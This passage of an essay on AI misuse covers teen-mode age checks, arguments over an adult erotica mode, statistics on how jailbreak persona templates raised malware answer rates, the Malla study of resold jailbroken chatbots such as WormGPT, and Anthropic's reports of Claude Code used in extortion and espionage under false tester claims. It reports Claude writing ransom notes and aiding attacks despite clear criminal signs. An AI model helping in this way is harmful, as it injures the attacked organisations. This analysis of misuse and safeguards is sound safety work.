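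OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 on August 18, 2026. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company would try to enrol all young users automatically. The teen version has tighter limits on explicit sexual content, violence and self-harm, among other subjects. Elgan (2026), a technology columnist, notes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that it also must not suggest it has personal feelings for the user. He regards the launch as an admission that OpenAI could make its chatbot safer for everyone but chooses not to.

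The American non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 requests, half before the launch and half afterwards on accounts registered to teenagers. In October it gave the teen version its worst rating, "unacceptable risk". Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the safeguards were not working as OpenAI had promised. According to Clubic's *ChatGPT pour les ados*, accounts registered to adults did not switch to the teen version over several days, even after the testers told ChatGPT that the user was younger. OpenAI disputes that the tests reflect how its safeguards work in practice.

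ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual role-play in these tests. The failure to recognise young users is less serious for erotica than it sounds, because ordinary adult accounts restrict erotica too. The mistakes would matter much more if OpenAI launched an adult mode that relied on the same system, because a teenager mistaken for an adult would then get material that almost no account can easily get now.

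The tests also show that claimed ages are hard to handle, because a system that ignores them will miss teenagers who tell the truth, while one that always believes them would let a teenager unlock adult content by typing a false age. A developer could reasonably believe users who say they are minors but require evidence from those who say they are adults, because falsely claiming to be a minor only leads to more restrictions.

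### Grok and the European ban

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has looser restrictions than ChatGPT and a "Spicy" mode. In early 2026, users flooded X, Musk's social network, with images that Grok had altered to undress people, some of them minors. Thubron reports that xAI changed the product in response to threats of legal action and bans in some regions. OpenAI's investors were worried about adult mode partly because of this scandal.

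The comparison with adult mode is inexact, because Altman had promised written erotica and the scandal concerned pictures of real people made without their consent. A company could allow written erotica about invented adults and still refuse to undress anyone in a photograph. But the scandal shows the limits of studying harm through jailbreaks. When a product is permissive, users can do serious damage without a persona prompt, and a test of jailbreak resistance would not detect it.

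The European Union has since amended its AI law to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban on intimate material covers images, so developers still decide whether to allow written erotica for adults.

### Whether adults should be able to get erotica

The first argument for allowing erotica is that adults can lawfully read and write it. A refusal protects nobody in particular when the characters are invented adults and the user has asked for the scene. Refusals can also be arbitrary, as GPT-4o's different treatment of men's and women's bodies suggests. The reactions of Replika users and frustrated Character.AI users show that people notice and resent such restrictions.

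Refusals also give people a reason to use jailbreak prompts. Someone who only wants a love scene may paste in a template that tells the model to ignore all its rules, including those about minors or violence. An adult mode would remove that reason and could leave the other rules in place. It would probably not satisfy users who want material that no mode would allow, but it should reduce the number of ordinary readers who learn to use jailbreaks.

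The worry about dependence has some support. Gupta and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to be "extremely addicted" to AI story generators and said they had just spent an entire week generating stories. The most prolific user in WildChat began nearly the same story thousands of times over several months. But people also reread books and rewatch films, and Gupta and colleagues cite research that finds such repetition pleasurable. It isn't possible to tell from their logs whether a user has a compulsion or a hobby, and neither example was specifically about erotica.

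Banning erotica is also a poorly targeted way to reduce dependence. In the Reddit communities, people wrote far more about companionship and romance than about sex, and a chatbot can encourage attachment without writing anything explicit. Android Authority mentions a lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's death, which alleges that he had come to treat the chatbot as a friend and confidant. The teen version forbids the chatbot from suggesting that it has feelings for the user, which addresses this risk more directly than limiting sex scenes does.

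Protecting minors is the strongest reason to delay allowing erotica, because it depends on whether age checks work, and the available evidence is discouraging. This argues against opening erotica to everyone a prediction system classifies as an adult. The argument is weaker against a mode that stays off until users prove their age, although some teenagers would still borrow an adult's account, and some adults would rather go without than hand over an identity document.

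Sexual content about real people requires their consent, but consent is no reason to prohibit a scene between invented adults. The reader's consent still matters. Some Character.AI users, whether adults or teenagers, objected when their stories turned sexual without their asking, and a permissive default would expose more people to unwanted sexual content. A separate mode that users have to switch on would suit them better than a general ban or general permission.

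## Hacking: malware requests, resold chatbots and claimed professions

Persona prompts changed how often ChatGPT answered malware questions far more than how often it answered pornography questions. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the average template raised GPT-3.5's answer rate on malware questions from 8.7% to 64.0%, and GPT-4's from 7.3% to 56.8%. GPT-3.5's biggest gain was on fraud questions, where its answer rate rose from 0.7% (one of 150 attempts) to 63.2%.

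The other models were less strict to begin with. PaLM 2, ChatGLM and Vicuna answered roughly half of the malware questions when asked directly, and the average template added between 2 and 18 percentage points. Dolly answered 86.7%, so a template could add little. Someone who wanted these questions answered in 2023 could have switched to another chatbot, though the code might have been worse.

Yu and colleagues found that 26% to 33% of attempts to obtain malware succeeded, depending on the jailbreak strategy. Only misinformation was easier to obtain. The best of five answers averaged only 0.84 to 1.11 out of 3 for detail, mostly because so many answers were refusals. Yu's team did not report a success rate without the jailbreak prompts, so their figures can't show how much the prompts increased it.

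Their results also suggest that a pretext works better for malware than for erotica. Prompts that disguised the user's intent, for instance as research, succeeded on 27% of malware attempts, close to the rates for role play (30%) and simulated AI (33%). For explicit content, they succeeded on 4% of attempts, compared with 12% for role play and 14% for simulated AI. The comparison is rough because the team had only ten such prompts, and some passed the request off as a joke. The difference is plausible, though, because many people study malware for a living and very few need an explicit scene for their research.

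Neither team tested whether the code worked. A convincingly detailed reply to a malware question can still contain a program that won't start, and one that does may be no better than what the user could have copied from a public website.

### Jailbreak prompts for sale

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the code, which they got from its sellers. They use "Malla" to mean a malicious service built on a language model. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, dating from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 that advertised such services. These came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services. The first appeared in April 2023, and the number of listings grew from two to twelve over July and August.

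The team obtained working samples of nine services, paying for seven and getting two for free. Three other sellers took the team's money and delivered nothing. Another refused to sell after becoming suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do.

At least three of the 14 services, and probably four, were either jailbreak prompts or ordinary models run with one. The uncertain case is EscapeGPT, which Lin and colleagues list among the services that used an "uncensored" model, meaning one that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. But its network traffic contained references to GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak setting, and their own classifier attributed its answers to GPT-3.5. Four other services used uncensored models, and one used GPT-3.5 with no jailbreak prompt that the researchers identified. They could not establish what the remaining five used.

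Three of the four uncensored services appear to have run on older OpenAI models, which the company still offered to paying developers. In total, six of the nine samples seem to have depended on OpenAI. The sellers' choices in 2023 fit Yu and colleagues' argument that attackers would still want commercial models because the available open ones were weaker or expensive to run.

Some buyers paid for jailbreaks they could have found for free. EscapeGPT cost $64.98 a month, while two other services cost only ten tokens of a forum's own currency. The character in EscapeGPT's hidden prompt closely resembled one that anyone could copy from Jailbreak Chat. When Lin and colleagues tried public jailbreak prompts, the output could be very similar to what the services produced.

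The researchers also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where users can build a chatbot from an existing model and their own prompt. Of these projects, 174 used GPT-3.5. The most typical words in their prompts include "character", "evil", "hacker" and "dan", so evidently many were persona prompts. The projects on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects there.

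That difference is weak evidence of interest in hacking, though Lin and colleagues regard it as a sign of alarming misuse. They screened the projects with a filter for "not safe for work" text, then counted any project that gave at least one usable answer when they asked for malware, a fraudulent email or a fake website. A chatbot built for erotica could pass both tests if its character would write anything, so many of the uses may have had nothing to do with crime.

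### Whether the code worked

To test quality, the team sent each service 31 malicious requests from the sellers' advertisements, three times each. When a request called for a program, they checked whether the answer contained code and whether the code compiled, meaning a computer could translate it into a form that runs.

| What lay behind the service | Services | Answers that contained code | Answers whose code compiled |
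|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | 4 | 14–78% | 5–67% |
| GPT-3.5, no jailbreak prompt identified | 1 | 35% | 22% |
| Older OpenAI model | 3 | 89–100% | 52–65% |
| Open uncensored model | 1 | 90% | 21% |

EscapeGPT had the best result of all nine, but the other three services built on jailbreak prompts did poorly, mainly because they often refused or returned empty answers. When they did produce code, it compiled between roughly a third and just over half of the time, not much less often than code from the older OpenAI models. A service's price did not indicate its quality.

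Code that compiles may still be harmless. Two security professionals reviewed 30 programs from the services and free projects that had all compiled and passed a set of antivirus scanners. They judged 26 malicious and four harmless. It is worrying that the scanners missed all 26, although scanners often rely on recognising programs already reported.

The services did much worse when the researchers asked for attacks on specific, publicly documented flaws. They produced 50 programs for two such flaws, of which 22 compiled and none succeeded against the vulnerable software. Most of the 22 just printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it. The team then tried 39 programs, including some written for a third flaw, on training software designed to be easy to break into, and seven worked. Lin and colleagues conclude that the services could produce basic attacks but not ones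 fitted to a particular target.

The services' phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, were also unimpressive. The team showed a mixture of real and fraudulent emails to 83 people, who identified 78% of the fraudulent emails written by the services but only 69% of those collected from elsewhere. The figures for fake websites were 73% and 58%. The participants were generally suspicious, and called around four in ten of the genuine emails phishing. They also didn't see the sender's address, which often reveals a fake.

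Lin and colleagues found no sign that criminals had used the malicious chatbots' output. No one had previously reported the chatbots' malware samples to the antivirus service the researchers checked, and none of the 71 phishing emails and 36,343 fake web pages in their comparison closely matched what the chatbots had written. The search could have missed cases, because a model can write the same program or email in many ways. The study gives much stronger evidence that malicious chatbots were sold than that they caused harm.

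### WormGPT and the buyers who got nothing

WormGPT was the most notorious of the services. Its seller charged about €109 a month. Two cryptocurrency addresses that Lin and colleagues linked to it received $28,325 in 84 payments between July 20 and September 12, 2023. The researchers also paid but never received access, and other buyers complained on forums of the same problem.

The revenue therefore measures demand for WormGPT, and perhaps the seller's talent for publicity, but not how useful WormGPT was. Lin and colleagues group it with services based on specially trained models, although they never obtained a sample to test. The seller later announced that the project was closing because of press attention, but the shop's website was still online in June 2024.

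By March 2024, only four of the nine services that the team had sampled still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the older models they depended on. New services kept appearing, however, and months after the researchers reported the free projects, 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available.

Criminals were still cheating one another in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude. Buyers got a different model, along with software that stole their Anthropic login details for resale. Other resellers supplied real access to Claude, using accounts and access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. (An access key lets a program use a model and bills its owner for the use.)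 These resellers didn't need a jailbreak prompt, because they were selling use of a capable model under someone else's name and at someone else's expense.

### The user takes the role

In two attacks that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the operators told Claude they were doing legitimate security work. They took on the false identity themselves, so Claude could remain the ordinary assistant.

The operators also worked through Claude Code, a tool for programmers that lets the model run commands on a computer, look at the results and decide what to do next. Such a system, called an agent, can do much of the work itself, whereas the people who had pasted DAN into ChatGPT had to carry out any instructions it gave them.

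Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic estimates that the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the operation compromised medical and financial records. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. The company banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity.

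It is unclear how much the claim to be an authorised tester contributed. Claude also helped work out how much each victim could afford and wrote the ransom notes, which no honest tester would need. Anthropic's reconstruction of one session lists illicit profit among the user's aims. Claude therefore had ample reason to reject the cover story, but it kept helping. The story may have mattered mostly at the start, with each later task following from the one before. Meincke and colleagues found that models comply more readily after agreeing to something earlier in the conversation, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

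#### A disputed espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the second attack in November. The company had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group posed as a security company doing defensive tests and targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

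Security researchers quickly objected. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes critics who called the account "made up" or exaggerated. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, noted that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would help other organisations recognise the same attacker. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the publicly available tools involved. A consultant quoted by the technology news site The Stack called the publication "90% Flex 10% Value". heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that several independent experts doubted how autonomous the attack really was.

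The missing traces are a serious fault, because outsiders could not check a claim that also advertised how capable Anthropic's product was. But they don't show that the campaign was invented. Anthropic could see the group's instructions to Claude, which the critics could not, and announcing that a foreign government has misused a product is an odd way to promote it. The 80 to 90% figure is harder to accept at face value. It is a share of the work, much of which is repetitive in a break-in, and the remaining 10 to 20% could include the decisions that everything else depended on.

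Anthropic's September 2026 account is easier to check. It gives indicators of compromise for several of the groups, and Microsoft had already described, in July, the same method of theft used in one espionage case. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and it stresses that they are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

### What attackers achieved in 2026, and what failed

In one of the 2026 cases, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included records of party donors and members. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. AI agents did nearly all the work in one theft that reached some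 200 organisations through their software supplier.

Most of the operations in Anthropic's account used agents in this way, often several at once, and some ran for hours or days with little supervision. People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had found and decided how to profit from it. Anthropic also distinguishes autonomy from harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

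The attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software, and none depended on an entirely new kind of technique. Defenders already know how to deal with these weaknesses, though many organisations don't do so in time.

The clearest failure was a Russian-speaking criminal's attempt to get access to a better model, a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal, who had earlier stolen data from a travel business, attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model and all failed, although the attacks did yield access keys belonging to one AI vendor.

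### Why a security job proves so little

Defenders ask a model for many of the same things as attackers. They look for flaws in their own software, write programs to confirm that a flaw is real, and examine malware to find out what it does. In OpenAI's example of the shopkeeper and the shoplifter, a model can tell the two apart by how they phrase the question, but in security work defenders and attackers can ask the same question and need the same code in response.

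Whether an attack on a computer system is a test or a crime usually depends on whether the system's owner has agreed to it. The model can't establish this by asking the user, since a criminal will also claim to have permission. Even a genuine job title doesn't prove permission, because a qualified tester is only allowed to attack a particular client's network for an agreed period.

The same person can also be both an attacker and a legitimate security researcher. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters broke into and extorted companies, and claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of them through bug-bounty schemes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. If the claim is true, the attacker would count as a real security researcher with a record of paid discoveries. In a separate espionage case, Anthropic identified two of the Chinese-speaking operators as computing students. One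 had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job at another.

A model can do better by judging all the requests together. The operator in the August 2025 case asked for ransom notes, and a request like that should outweigh any claim to have permission. But this helps only when the requests reveal a criminal purpose. Someone who uses a model only to find a flaw, and does the stealing separately, may never ask it for anything that a defender wouldn't.

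### Vetted access

Under a trusted or vetted access programme, a company offers a restricted model only to people and organisations it has approved. Approved users can get help that the company withholds from the public, and the company knows whom to hold responsible.

The little evidence on misuse of restricted models is encouraging but hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, whose safeguards greatly limit the help they give attackers. All the hacking cases it describes involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The restrictions may be working, or attackers may have seen no need for anything more because they were already achieving so much with the models they had.

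A company can vet an applicant by checking their passport and employer, but if the account is later stolen, the company may not know who is using it. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, mixing the traffic with that of the rightful owners. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. Someone who stole an approved account would also gain the owner's good reputation. Anthropic reports that criminals have already tried to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes, AI vendors and the outside organisations that evaluate models.

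Such programmes may also leave out people who do legitimate security work. A large security company can easily show what it does, but this may be much harder for a student, a volunteer who maintains free software, or the only person looking after a small hospital's computers. Their systems need protecting too. If approval depends on having a well-known employer, the best help will go to organisations that already have the best defences. Those left out would still face attackers who can download agent tools made for security testing, several of which appeared in the 2026 cases.

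These objections are good reasons to design the checks carefully, but weak reasons to give everyone the same access. A programme could accept proof that somebody controls the system they want to test, which is more relevant than who employs them. It could also watch approved accounts for sudden changes in targets or working habits. Neither measure would catch an insider who attacks only the systems they are allowed to test, but someone with that access could do damage without a chatbot.

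### Novices and experts

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available. Measuring it requires comparing similar people who attempt the same attack with and without the model. Neither the template tests nor Lin's study did this, and Anthropic's investigations couldn't, because the company sees only the people who used Claude. Anthropic instead estimates how Claude affected the speed, scale and depth of an operation by judging what the attackers could have done without it.

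The evidence is stronger for people who already had some skill. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person can now do what once took a team, in remarks reproduced by OODA Loop. He limited this claim to experts, beginning it with "If you're a sophisticated actor". The 2026 cases fit this description. The espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products began to detect it, which its programmers would otherwise have had to do by hand each time.

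Anthropic argues that people no longer need much technical skill to carry out sophisticated attacks. It reported in 2025 that people with few technical skills had developed ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. It also described North Korean workers who had obtained programming jobs at foreign companies under false pretences and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude. But these workers mostly asked for ordinary programming help, which no content policy would forbid.

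The 2026 hacking cases offer less support for the claim about novices than Anthropic suggests. The activist built a custom scanning tool and exploited an undocumented flaw. Claude helped, but someone still had to recognise that this was worth doing. The students were training for the profession. Anthropic can tell that an operation looks more advanced than its operator, but it has no independent measure of what the operator already knew.

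Still, agents probably help beginners more than the chatbots of 2023 did. When a jailbroken GPT-3.5 produced a program that didn't compile, a novice lacked the skill to fix it. An agent can run the program, read the error message and try again. It can also explain an unfamiliar system that its user has just broken into. But a beginner who relies on an agent may be easier to catch, because people who don't understand what a tool is doing are unlikely to notice the traces it leaves.

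A jailbreak prompt helps a hacker only if the model would otherwise have refused and the hacker had no equally good alternative. In 2023 there were plenty of alternatives and the jailbroken answers were often useless, so DAN probably did little for hackers of any skill level. Access to a strong agent helps much more, and a false claim of permission may be enough to get that help. Anthropic expects the main effect to be economic. Cheaper attacks let attackers target victims who were previously not worth the trouble.
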